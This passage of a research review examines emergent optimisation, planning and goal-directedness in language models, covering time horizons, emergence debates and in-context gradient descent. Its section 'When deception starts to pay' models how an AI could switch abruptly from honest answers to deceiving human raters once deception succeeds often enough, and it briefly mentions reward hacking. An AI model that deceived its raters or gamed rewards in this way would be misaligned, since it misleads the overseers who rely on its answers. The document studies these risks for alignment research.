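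The standard model of test results treats ability as something of which more is always better. The probability of success is $\sigma(a(\theta - b))$, where $\theta$ is the model's ability, $b$ is the difficulty of the question, $a$ sets how sharply difficulty matters, and $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. For a propensity, too much can be as harmful as too little, so Romero-Alvarado and colleagues use a lower limit $b_l$ and an upper limit $b_u$:

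$$P(\text{success}) \propto \sigma\big(a(\theta - b_l)\big)\;\sigma\big(a(b_u - \theta)\big)$$

The probability is high only when $\theta$ lies between the limits. Estimates of ability and propensity together predicted the models' results better than either alone. The same shape may suit goal pursuit, because a user generally wants an agent to measure the blocks carefully but not to spend a week doing it.

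### Time horizons

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by the evaluation group METR, defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task at which it is expected to succeed half the time. Task length is measured by how long a human expert would take, not how long the model works, which is usually much less.

METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. A program then runs each model six times on every task. METR fits the results with the same S-shaped curve, where $t$ is the human time for a task and $h$ is the horizon:

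$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(a(\log h - \log t)\big)$$

At $t = h$ the probability is one half. The humans have no more background on each task than the model does, so a two-hour task is roughly one that a new employee could finish in two hours.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025) put the time horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet at about 50 minutes. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*, says the update added tasks that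 take people far longer and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

The same summary gives a doubling time of four months for the original plot. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a later version of the March 2025 paper, gives about seven months for the whole period since 2019 and notes that the pace may have increased since 2024.

The trend does not depend much on the details of the method. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated it while allowing for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were less certain. A systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

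### What the rise shows

This is strong evidence of growing long-horizon capability. METR chooses tasks that cannot be split into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems would not count as a thousand-hour task. A typical long task is repairing a complex system where each repair reveals a new fault and the next step depends on what the agent has already tried. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the rise mainly to models being more reliable and adapting better to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. A model that only continued with whatever usually comes next would struggle to recover from its own errors on such a long task.

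But the benchmark's horizon measures the length of the work, while Steinhardt's time horizon measures how far ahead a system looks. An agent could finish a very long task by running the tests, fixing the first error, and repeating. This hill-climbing would score the same as following a plan made at the start. It may work even on tasks that are hard to split up, provided the tests give useful feedback along the way.

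Like any other score, the figures also combine what a model can do with how reliably it does it. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes succeeded every time on roughly a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. It evidently had some ability to do the tasks with mixed results, so greater reliability could lengthen its horizon without any new skills. *How to game the METR plot* argues that the horizon may add little information beyond ordinary benchmark accuracy.

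A smooth trend in time horizons does not show that the models' underlying abilities or methods changed smoothly. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analyses results from 228 tasks and 26 models and reports that difficulty barely rises between two-minute tasks and 30-minute tasks. Raising a model's horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Because the horizon summarises performance over many tasks, some models could also have switched from hill-climbing to planning on a few of them without visibly changing the curve.

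The range of tasks is also limited, and breadth is one of the two parts of optimisation power. The November update included some tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America also reports that METR's staff found none of the evaluations that models designed for them useful. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI's own work. None of the models, including the two at the top of Epoch's capabilities index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. These results could mean that the models lacked the ability or that they did not apply it.

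### Changing the goal or the route

Psychologists distinguish habits from goal-directed action by training an animal to press a lever for food, then making the food unappealing. An animal that keeps pressing is acting from habit, while one that stops was pressing to get the food. Similar tests can work for language models if researchers change the situation so that habit and goal would lead to different actions.

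Suppose an agent usually books the cheapest flight from London to Paris. Researchers could change the goal by asking for the lowest emissions, and see whether it switches to the train. They could block its usual method by taking the booking site offline. Or they could add a better but unusual option, such as a ticket the company has already paid for, mentioned in a note in a shared folder. An agent that chooses by consequences should adjust in each case, if it can find out what has changed.

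In February 2026, Arghal, Chen and colleagues ran simpler tests of this kind for *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, a text map of a grid and asked it to reach a goal square one move at a time. On 7 by 7 grids, 97% of its moves were optimal, compared with 79% on 15 by 15 grids. Swapping the start and the goal, rotating the map or reflecting it made no significant difference. That rules out a simple preference for certain directions, but the goal in every version was still to reach the marked square.

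When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. This may not show that the model was taking an indirect route to serve the goal, because the prompt explained what keys and doors do, and fetching keys is a familiar part of many games. The researchers therefore removed the door and left the key. The model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards it. When two routes to the goal were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the model collected the key in 67% of runs. It mostly followed the goal but was somewhat influenced by a habit of collecting keys, and a test with only the locked door would have missed that habit.

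Arghal and colleagues also tested whether the model's mistakes came from an inaccurate internal map. They trained a decoder, a small separate network, to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. It identified around 70% of squares correctly and, on average, placed both the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions. An average of 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the reconstructed one. Those mistakes may reflect an inaccurate map rather than weak pursuit of the goal. The 58% is probably somewhat too high as a measure of such mistakes, because two of the four possible moves are often equally good, so some wrong moves would be right on an inaccurate map by chance.

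Another decoder predicted the next ten moves all at once. It could not use one predicted move to predict the next, so it was less likely to produce a plan that wasn't in the model's activity. It got the first move right 41.5% of the time using activity from before the model wrote out its reasoning, and 66.5% using activity from afterwards. The earlier activity was better for predicting the first five moves together. With it, the decoder got all five right 7.3% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing. However, paths through a grid often continue in a straight line, so random guessing is easy to beat. It is also unclear whether the model uses this information. In preliminary experiments, the researchers replaced parts of the model's internal activity with activity from a different map, and its choice of move changed only when they did so in all layers at once.

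In further tests, researchers should first tell the model to take the new route, to check that it can. They should also repeat each test, because a failure may come from inconsistency between attempts (error-incoherence) rather than a settled habit. An unusual route may also be reward hacking, and exposing that requires held-out tests, like the hidden ones in SpecBench.

To find out whether optimising has emerged with scale, researchers would have to run the same tests on models of different sizes. The most informative result would be that a small and a large model can both take the better route when told to, but only the large one takes it unprompted. The two models might score the same on a benchmark that never offers a choice of routes.

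## Why behaviour can change suddenly while training loss falls smoothly

Training loss is an average over very many predictions, so it can fall smoothly while a single ability or habit appears suddenly. The jump may come from the scoring rule, from the model switching between strategies it already had, or from the model abruptly learning a new skill. The scoring rule affects only how progress looks, so emergent optimisation would have to begin in one of the other two ways, which change what the model does.

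### Scores without partial credit

Many of the jumps that Wei and colleagues collected came from tests that give no credit for a partly correct answer. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that such tests can make steady improvement look sudden. Suppose the correct answer is $L$ tokens long, and a model gets each token right with probability $p$, independently of the others. It then matches the whole answer with probability $p^L$. For an answer of ten tokens:

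| Chance of getting each token right | Exact matches | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.6% | 4 |
| 0.80 | 11% | 2 |
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.5 |

A plot of exact matches would stay near zero and then climb steeply, even though the same models would be producing steadily fewer wrong tokens. Small test sets exaggerate the effect, because a model with a true accuracy of 0.6% has about a 55% chance of getting none of 100 questions right.

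Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on four GPT-3 models, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, using two tasks that other researchers had listed as emergent: multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. Under exact matching, scores on the longer answers jumped as model size increased. They then rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, which is roughly the number of tokens that must be changed, added or deleted to correct the answer, and found steady improvement. With more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance under exact matching, and accuracy fell with answer length roughly as $p^L$.

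They also re-examined the abilities that other researchers had marked as emergent in BIG-Bench. More than 92% of these appeared under one of two scoring rules, either exact matching or a multiple-choice rule that gives 1 if the correct option has the highest probability and 0 otherwise. This figure is hard to interpret without the share of all BIG-Bench results that use those two rules, since the most common rules would probably top the list anyway. They demonstrated the effect more directly in image networks, where they deliberately produced apparent jumps by choosing a strict enough score.

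The formula can also be used to estimate accuracy per digit from accuracy on whole answers. For three-digit addition, Berti and colleagues quote whole-answer accuracies of 1% for a model with 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. If every answer consisted of three independent digits, the accuracy per digit would be about 22%, 43% and 93%. That is a gain of 19 percentage points per doubling in size between the two smaller models, and 13 points per doubling after that. The jump from 8% to 80% covers almost four doublings with no model in between, and by this estimate progress did not speed up. The estimate is rough because, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, errors are not really independent. For instance, a mistake in carrying can make two digits wrong.

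### Jumps that survive partial credit

Schaeffer told Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, that the mirage exists only because of "the programmers' choice of metric", but the evidence does not support a claim that broad.

Berti and colleagues object to using edit distance for arithmetic. If a model answers 2724 to 4237 + 5487, it has only one token wrong, but the correct answer is 9724, so it is out by 7,000. They also point out that the plots with extra test questions use a logarithmic axis, on which a rise from 10% to nearly 100% looks gentle. Finally, they object to the cut-off for calling a result emergent in part of the BIG-Bench analysis. Schaeffer and colleagues divided the range of scores by the typical change in score between neighbouring model sizes and required this ratio to exceed 100. Four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would get only 8.5.

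Wei and colleagues found that some jumps also appeared under measures that give partial credit, in tasks on modular arithmetic, the periodic table, phonetic transcription and translation from French.

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) give the most detailed reply in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens and tested them at regular intervals. On eight of twelve benchmarks, scores rose from the start as the training loss fell. On the other four, including MMLU and a set of school mathematics problems, all three models scored at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve. For MMLU and a similar Chinese exam, Du and colleagues replaced accuracy with the probability of the correct option, and the threshold remained.

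They also used the Brier score, a continuous measure under which Schaeffer and colleagues had seen jumps disappear in Google's LaMDA models. It adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the correct answer, so lower is better. The Brier score improved before the loss reached 2.2, but that improvement need not reflect any knowledge of the answers. A model that puts all its confidence in a random one of four options averages 1.5, while a model that gives each option 25% gets 0.75. A model can therefore halve its score by spreading its confidence evenly, without learning anything about the subject. An average below 0.75 does require better predictions than uniform guessing, and the models reached that level at the same loss threshold as before.

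The scores Du and colleagues measured climbed gradually after the threshold, which is closer to a bend than a jump. The threshold value of 2.2 is specific to their training text and how they divided it into tokens. Berti and colleagues describe a sharper change, found by Gu and colleagues (2025), who mixed invented biographies into a large body of web text. When biographies made up less than a certain share of the text, the model memorised almost none of them, even after seeing each fact thousands of times. Model size had a similar threshold, and both thresholds were visible in the loss on held-back text.

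By contrast, Sun and Wang (2025), whose study Berti and colleagues also summarise, found no sharp transitions across thousands of public models and twelve benchmarks. But their curves combine many model families, and if each family has its threshold at a different size, the combined curve will be smooth even if every family's performance jumps. *From Approximation to Emergence* seems right that scoring rules and mixtures of easy and hard items partly explain many reported jumps, and that some others are real.

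### When deception starts to pay

A model can change its behaviour abruptly without learning anything abruptly. Steinhardt gives an example in which human supervisors rate a model's answers from 1 to 7. An honest answer earns 6, a deceptive answer earns 6.5 if nobody notices, and a deceptive answer that someone catches earns 1. If the model can deceive successfully with probability $q$, deception has the higher expected rating when

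$$6.5q + 1(1-q) > 6, \qquad\text{so}\qquad q > \frac{5}{5.5} \approx 0.91$$

If a model always picks the option with the higher expected rating, a small increase in skill from $q = 0.90$ to $q = 0.92$ would take it from never deceiving to always deceiving.

In practice some questions are easier to deceive people about than others. Suppose the success rate varies across inputs in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points (counting anything above 100% as 100%), and the model deceives wherever doing so pays:

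| Average success rate of deception | Share of inputs on which deception pays | Average rating per answer |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.5% | 6.00 |
| 90% | 43% | 6.08 |
| 95% | 79% | 6.23 |

Because of the variation, deception increases steeply rather than all at once. It still goes from rare to usual while the underlying skill improves by 15 points. The average rating rises by less than 4%, so someone who tracked only this proxy reward would see a slightly better model.

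Changing the metric cannot remove this jump. Schaeffer and colleagues scored the same outputs differently, but here the outputs differ, because the better deceiver gives false answers where the other gave true ones. Any measure that separates honest answers from deceptive ones will show the change. The average rating looks smooth only because it does not separate them. At the threshold, both strategies earn the same rating, so switching from one to the other does not make the average jump.

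The steepness depends on several assumptions. One is that the model, or the training process that shapes it, reliably favours the strategy with the higher expected reward. A model that did so less reliably might deceive with probability $\sigma(g/0.5)$, where $g = 5.5q - 5$ is the expected gain from deceiving and $\sigma$ is the S-shaped curve used earlier for test results. It would deceive 23% of the time on an input with a success rate of 80% and 61% of the time on one with a success rate of 95%, which is a much gentler rise. The rise is also gentler if success rates vary more between inputs. With a standard deviation of 15 points instead of 5, the share of inputs on which deceiving has a positive expected gain goes from 23% to 61% as the average success rate rises from 80% to 95%.

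The model must also respond to its chances on each input, not just to the average. If it could estimate only the average, it would switch on every input at once. The model must also have given deceptive answers during training, because reinforcement learning cannot reward an answer that the model never gives. A model might therefore pass 91% and stay honest for a long time, or permanently.

The threshold also depends on the ratings. If an honest answer is rated $h$, an undetected deception $u$ and a detected one $c$, deception breaks even at a success rate of $(h-c)/(u-c)$. Raising the rating for a detected deception from 1 to 4 would lower the threshold from 91% to 80%. Steinhardt chose his numbers as an illustration, and nobody measured them in a real model, but Pan and colleagues reported phase transitions in reward hacking among simulated agents.

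Planning could take over from simpler behaviour in the same way, just as chain-of-thought reasoning helped only once models made few enough mistakes per step. If a ten-step plan is worth attempting only when it works at least 91% of the time, each step has to succeed about 99% of the time. An improvement from 97.8% to 99.5% per step would then be enough to make planning the better choice. The $p^L$ formula applies here because one failed step makes the whole plan fail, however researchers score it.

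### How small jumps add up to a smooth curve

The remaining possibility is that networks learn in jumps. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed a way to reconcile this with scaling laws. They suppose that predicting text requires a very large number of separate skills and pieces of knowledge, which they call quanta. A network either has a given quantum or does not. It acquires the most useful ones first, and their usefulness follows a power law, so that the $k$-th quantum helps with a fraction of tokens

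$$p_k \propto k^{-(\alpha+1)}$$

Suppose each quantum lowers the loss by the same amount on the tokens where it helps. Once a network has learned the first $n$, the loss it could still remove is proportional to the combined frequency of all the rest:

$$L_n - L_\infty \;\propto \sum_{k>n} k^{-(\alpha+1)} \approx \frac{n^{-\alpha}}{\alpha}$$

If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, $n$ grows in proportion to model size, and the loss follows a power law in size with exponent $\alpha$. Kaplan and colleagues found a law of the same form.

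Michaud and colleagues built an artificial task that fits these assumptions. Each input contains 100 random bits and a label for one of 500 subtasks. In each subtask, the network must determine whether three particular bits contain an odd or even number of ones. The subtasks vary in frequency, with $\alpha = 0.4$. On any one subtask, the network made no progress for a while and then learned it quickly. These transitions came at different times, and the average loss fell smoothly.

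The hundredth most common subtask accounts for about 0.055% of the examples. Until the network learns this subtask, it can only guess, so its loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ per example. Afterwards the loss is close to zero. Accuracy on the subtask rises from 50% to nearly 100%, but the average loss over all examples falls by only about 0.0004, which is too little to notice on the curve.

Real language models fit the theory less well. Michaud and colleagues examined Pythia, a family of open models of different sizes. The loss on some tokens dropped sharply at a single model size, but on most it improved at several sizes. This is consistent with the theory if most tokens depend on many quanta. The next word in a conversation between two physicists, for instance, might depend on grammar, physics and what the speakers have just said. But this explanation makes the theory hard to refute, since any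 gradual improvement could be the sum of many hidden jumps. Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete. They also note that some of the sharp drops could be noise, because they had only one training run at each size.

The theory also usually underestimates the exponent for training steps, though it predicts the exponent for model size well (*Physics of Skill Learning*, 2025). If the size exponent is $\alpha$, the theory implies that the exponent for steps should be $\alpha/(\alpha+1)$, which is slightly smaller. In the fits by Kaplan and colleagues, the size exponent was 0.076, which implies about 0.07 for steps, but the fitted value was 0.76.

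Dividing up the loss gives more direct evidence of hidden jumps. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025), Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra trained a small model to add three-digit numbers and grouped its predictions by when their loss fell. These groups matched the positions of the digits in the answer. The researchers then split each change in loss by the direction in which the parameters had moved, and grouped the predictions again. This time they also found a group for carrying, which had not been visible even in the loss on individual predictions. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) describes some training runs of BERT, an earlier language model, in which the model made a series of breakthroughs in using contexts of different lengths while the overall loss looked smooth.

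### Same training, different outcome

Most scaling curves use one training run for each model size. A run starts from a random seed, a number that fixes the initial parameters and the order of the training data. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small transformers on tasks such as adding numbers longer than any in the training examples. They varied only the seed and the model size. At many sizes, the runs fell into two clusters, one that had learned the task and one that had not. As the models grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually.

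A gradual rise in the average score can look like a jump when only one model is trained at each size. Suppose successful runs score 90% and failed ones 10%, and the chance of success at three model sizes is 30%, 50% and 70%. The average score rises evenly, from 34% to 50% to 66%. But someone who trains one model at each size has about a one in four chance of seeing scores of 10%, 10% and 90%. Zhao, Qin and colleagues found real examples where one random seed gave an abrupt curve and another gave a nearly straight line on the same task.

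They ran a similar experiment on Qwen2.5, Alibaba's family of language models. Training large models from scratch 80 times would have cost too much, so they reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values and continued training on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. When 10% of the mixture was MMLU, the runs of the 0.5-billion-parameter model again split into two clusters. One cluster scored near zero because those runs had not learned to answer in the multiple-choice format, and the other scored 25% or more. The 1.5-billion-parameter model consistently reached about 25% or better. The clusters also appeared when they measured performance by loss on MMLU, which is continuous, so the scoring rule had not created them. The Qwen models' training loss showed no such split.

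In a third experiment, which is closer to a choice between strategies, researchers trained small models to turn English statements into questions. Turning "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?" is consistent with moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main one. The two rules give different results only on sentences such as "The unicorn that can swim does sing", where the first auxiliary is "can" and the main one is "does". The training questions included no sentences of this kind. When tested on them, models with three layers applied neither rule consistently and scored around 70%. Most runs with six layers scored 100% by correctly moving the main auxiliary, but some scored 0% by moving the first. The larger models were more consistent, but neither their size nor their success on the training questions determined which rule they followed.

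Variation between training runs makes it harder to tell whether a behaviour needs a certain scale. On the addition task, a few runs succeeded at model sizes well below the one where most did. A small model that shows no sign of planning may therefore come from an unlucky run.

### Attention patterns that appear at random times

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (June 2026) looked for what changes inside a network when a capability appears. A transformer contains many attention heads. For each token, a head assigns weights to the tokens before it, and these weights determine how much information the head takes from each one. The weights form the head's attention pattern, which is sparse if only a few tokens receive much weight.

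The researchers used Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds for each size and 154 snapshots per run. In one simple task, the model was given a sequence of numbers, then the same sequence without its last number, which it had to supply. In others, it had to complete a repeated word, continue a numbered list, or work out which of two people in a sentence received something. The researchers counted a capability as present from the first snapshot in which the correct token was the model's most likely prediction.

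All ten runs at 160 million parameters and all ten at 410 million learned to complete the number sequence, but some runs of the smaller models never did. Among runs of the same size, the capability appeared at widely different points in training, and on average it appeared earlier in larger models. The probability of the correct token stayed very low and then rose sharply between two neighbouring snapshots, which are 1,000 steps apart for most of the 143,000-step run.

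To find the cause, Baherwani and colleagues took the snapshot just before each jump and replaced its attention patterns, one head at a time, with those from the snapshot just after. They picked the 16 heads whose new patterns most raised the probability of the correct token, then replaced all 16 patterns together. This recovered most of the improvement, although the rest of the network was still the earlier version. No single head was enough; completing the number sequence, for example, took one head that attended to the previous token and another that found the matching place in the first copy.

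This intervention is stronger evidence than the plots. Probability can jump even when loss falls steadily, because it depends exponentially on loss. If the loss on one token fell steadily from 7 to 1, the token's probability would rise from 0.1% to 37%, with most of the rise at the end. Replacing the patterns shows that they were the main thing the model lacked. However, the researchers chose the heads for their effect on the same prompt, and other prompts for the same task could show jumps at other times. In the 410-million-parameter models, the most important heads for different prompts overlapped nearly five times as much as expected by chance, but the overlap was far from complete.

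Artificial tasks helped to explain why the learning is abrupt. In one, each output bit depends on whether three particular bits out of 16 contain an odd number of ones. Attending to only two of those three doesn't help, because the output is still equally likely to be 0 or 1. A nearly correct attention pattern is therefore no better than a useless one, and training has little to guide it until a head comes close to the full pattern. The networks struggled most when each output depended on about half of the bits, which is also when there are the most combinations to choose from. There are 12,870 ways to choose eight bits from 16, compared with 560 ways to choose three.

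Longer inputs also made the search harder. In another task, each output depended on just three neighbouring cells in the previous row of a grid. With rows of 512 cells, the network made no progress in 10,000 training steps. When the researchers nudged its attention towards the correct cells, it started to improve after about 100 steps, whatever the row length.

Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each attention head acts as a separate attempt to find the pattern, and larger models have more heads. That would explain why larger models tend to find it sooner, though still at an unpredictable time. However, all the language models in the study had fewer than a billion parameters, and nobody has shown that a complex behaviour such as planning depends on a few attention patterns.

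### Telling the causes apart

A researcher who sees a behaviour appear suddenly could test the possible causes as follows.

1. Score the same outputs with at least two continuous measures, such as the probability of the correct answer and the number of wrong tokens. Add test questions until the weakest models' scores are clearly different from zero, and plot easy and hard questions separately. If the jump disappears, the scoring rule or the mixture of questions probably produced it. A single continuous measure is not enough, as the Brier scores on MMLU showed.

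2. Train several models of each size from different seeds and plot every run as well as the average. If half of all runs at some size would succeed, three runs have a 25% chance of all turning out the same way, compared with 0.2% for ten runs. Two clusters under a continuous measure suggest that some runs have learned a skill or rule that the others have not. For large models, resetting the last layers is a cheaper substitute, but it leaves out any variation that arises earlier in the network.

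3. Add model sizes and training snapshots around the jump. If random learning is the cause, individual runs should jump at scattered points while the share of successful runs rises gradually. If the cause is a choice between strategies, runs should switch at about the same success rate, even if they reach that rate at different sizes. Changing the rewards and training again should then move the switch to a new and calculable success rate.

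4. Count how often the model uses each strategy, and report those counts apart from its score. Then check, as in the tests of alternative routes, whether models from before the jump can carry out the new strategy when told to. If they can, the change lies in what they choose, and if not, they probably had yet to learn it.

A single jump in behaviour can have more than one cause. A network might abruptly learn an attention pattern that makes each step of a plan slightly more reliable, and that could make the whole plan reliable enough to work better than not planning. The strategy counts would then jump because the network chose to plan, but it would have made that choice because of the attention pattern it had just learned. To separate the two causes, researchers would need snapshots close enough together to show whether the attention pattern or the choice changed first, and a way to recognise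 a plan inside the network.

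## Optimisation and planning inside the network

A plan inside a network is hard to recognise without knowing what form it would take. Gradient descent, which trains these networks by lowering their loss step by step, is easier to look for because researchers can write down exactly what it should compute. A network that ran gradient descent on the contents of its prompt would be the most literal case of an optimiser inside a model.

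### Gradient descent in an attention layer

A single attention layer can carry out one step of gradient descent, as von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues showed in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2022). The step updates a much smaller model, such as a straight line fitted to the examples in the prompt, while the layer's own parameters stay fixed.

Suppose the prompt contains $N$ pairs of numbers $(x_i, y_i)$ followed by a new $x$, and the network has to supply the matching $y$. One way to do this is to fit a line $y = wx$ to the pairs by reducing its squared error:

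$$L(w) = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(wx_i - y_i)^2$$

With step size $\eta$, one step of gradient descent changes $w$ by

$$\Delta w = -\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(wx_i - y_i)\,x_i$$

Take the points (1, 2) and (2, 4), a starting weight of 0 and a step size of 0.2. The line's errors at the two points are −2 and −4, so

$$\Delta w = -\frac{0.2}{2}\big[(-2)(1) + (-4)(2)\big] = 1$$

The new line is $y = x$, which predicts 3 at $x = 3$. Both points lie on $y = 2x$, so the right answer is 6, and one step has moved the prediction halfway there.

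The attention layer reaches the same number without ever computing $w$. For each earlier token, an attention head multiplies a query, which it computes from the current token, by a key, which it computes from the earlier one. The product determines how much of the earlier token's value the head adds to the current token. In this construction each token holds a whole pair. The queries and keys are the $x$ numbers, and the values are the $y$ numbers (strictly, the errors of the starting line, with a change of sign at the end). The layer then multiplies the total by $\eta/N$, which is 0.1:

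$$0.1 \times \big[(1 \times 3) \times 2 + (2 \times 3) \times 4\big] = 0.1 \times (6 + 24) = 3$$

The two calculations differ only in when they multiply by 3. Gradient descent does it after adding up the products of $x_i$ and $y_i$, while attention does it from the start. A second layer can take a second step, which brings the prediction to 4.5, and a third layer can bring it to 5.25.

A layer that could do this might never learn to, so von Oswald and colleagues trained one on a stream of random problems of this kind, most with ten examples and ten input numbers per example. Its predictions matched those of one gradient step almost perfectly. After a simple rescaling, averaging its parameters with the ones they had worked out by hand left the loss unchanged, so training had found essentially the same solution. The layer and the gradient step also got worse in the same way on inputs larger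 than any in training. Deeper networks did better than plain gradient descent with one step per layer, but closely matched a variant that also transforms the inputs at each step.

These networks were trained only on regression problems and used linear attention, which leaves out the softmax, the function that turns attention scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The match was less close when the softmax was restored. Von Oswald and colleagues expected their result to explain only a limited part of how transformers learn from a prompt.

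### The dispute over pretrained language models

The claim that ordinary pretraining produces parameters that run gradient descent is much stronger than the claim that such parameters exist. *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2023) argues that researchers had treated evidence for the weaker claim as evidence for the stronger one. In a model the size of LLaMA-7B, the hand-built construction would need key and query matrices in which more than 99.99% of the entries are zero, and the real matrices are far less sparse. The construction also divides by the number of examples, and it isn't clear how a trained model would come to have the right number built in.

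Their other argument is that language models are sensitive to the order of the examples in a prompt. Gradient descent averages the error over all the examples, so shuffling them makes no difference. For LLaMA-7B, the order mattered more than it did even for versions of gradient descent that take examples in sequence. This rules out an exact match, but the two could still be roughly similar. Shen and colleagues call the equivalence an open hypothesis.

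The main evidence for real language models had come from a 2023 paper by Dai and colleagues, which reported that putting examples in the prompt shifts a model's internal activity in a similar direction to fine-tuning the model on the same examples. *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch, Magar and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison and added a baseline of untrained models, which cannot learn from a prompt. The untrained models scored about as well. On one set of film reviews, the similarity was 0.05 for the trained model and 0.09 for an untrained one, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The trained model did better on a second measure, which compares attention weights, but only on three of five datasets.

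Deutch and colleagues also point out that fine-tuning changes each layer using an error signal passed back through the later layers, whereas when a model reads a prompt, each layer receives information only from earlier layers. A version of gradient descent with this restriction raised the average similarity from 0.10 to 0.17, which is still low.

In *Learning without training*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) prove that a transformer block reading a prompt gives exactly the same output as it would without the prompt if some of its weights were slightly different. These hypothetical weights change as the prompt gets longer, and the changes can be written as gradient descent. This equivalence reveals little about optimisation, because, as Dherin and colleagues note, any series of additions can be written as gradient steps on some loss if the loss is chosen afterwards. The result holds even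 for a network with random parameters. It is more informative if the loss measures success at a recognisable task. Dherin and colleagues prove that it can for linear attention with suitable weights, and for ordinary attention they rely on experiments with simple linear functions.

Algorithms other than gradient descent could explain learning from a prompt at least as well. Narnoli and Surdeanu (2026), in *The Alchemy of Thought*, gave three language models and two simple classifiers the same labelled examples. One classifier was trained by gradient descent, and the other used nearest neighbours, copying the most common label among the most similar examples. The language models' answers agreed slightly more often with the nearest-neighbour classifier than with the other. When the examples were less relevant to the question, the language models resembled neither classifier. On a set of film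 reviews, for instance, both classifiers got about 72% right from ten examples and GPT-4o-mini got 92%, presumably because it had already learned to recognise favourable reviews.

A more direct test is to look for the error signal that gradient descent needs. Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026), in *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, did this with sentences like "I gave her a book" and "I gave a book to her". Each verb tends to favour one of these two forms, and both people and language models adapt more when they meet a verb in its less usual form, as if they were learning from an error. The researchers averaged Llama-2-13B's internal activity over prompts of this kind to make steering vectors, then added these to its activity on new prompts. The vectors contained information about how surprising the examples had been, but the model did not seem to use it. Adding the vectors reproduced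 the basic tendency to repeat a form, but did not make the model adapt more to the surprising examples. Steering vectors capture only part of what happens when a model reads a prompt, so this doesn't rule out error-driven learning.

### Why fitting a prompt is not pursuing a goal

Suppose large language models do run gradient descent on their prompts, and that in the worked example $x$ is a company's spending on advertising and $y$ is its sales. The layer would estimate the sales that go with a spending level of 3. It would not act to raise sales, and it would fit a failing company's figures just as readily. It would reduce error on numbers already in the prompt, and it could change only its own estimate.

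On Steinhardt's two axes, this is optimisation with almost no time horizon and almost no breadth. It also fits poorly with the definition by Hubinger and colleagues, although von Oswald and colleagues call their trained networks mesa-optimisers. One gradient step follows a fixed formula, and the layer never compares candidate lines. The ability could still be useful to a system that plans, since choosing an action by its consequences requires estimating what each action leads to, but a system could make such estimates whatever its goal, or without having one.

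### Two conditions for a latent plan

A plan concerns something the model has yet to write. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, say that a model engages in latent planning if it has an internal representation of a later word or concept that meets two conditions:

1. Forward planning: the representation causes the model to produce that word or concept later, and not just as the very next token.
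2. Backward planning: the representation also causes the model to write words in between that prepare for it.

Earlier studies mostly used probes, small decoders like those in the chess and grid studies, but trained to predict a future word from a model's internal activity. If the probe succeeds, the activity contains information about the future word, but this doesn't show that the model is planning. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that only ever outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict its output many steps ahead, even though the task requires no planning.

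Forward planning alone isn't enough either. When a model processes "The capital of Texas", it may already represent "Austin", and removing that representation may stop it from outputting "Austin" later. But "is" comes next whichever city follows, so the representation probably didn't affect the words before "Austin".

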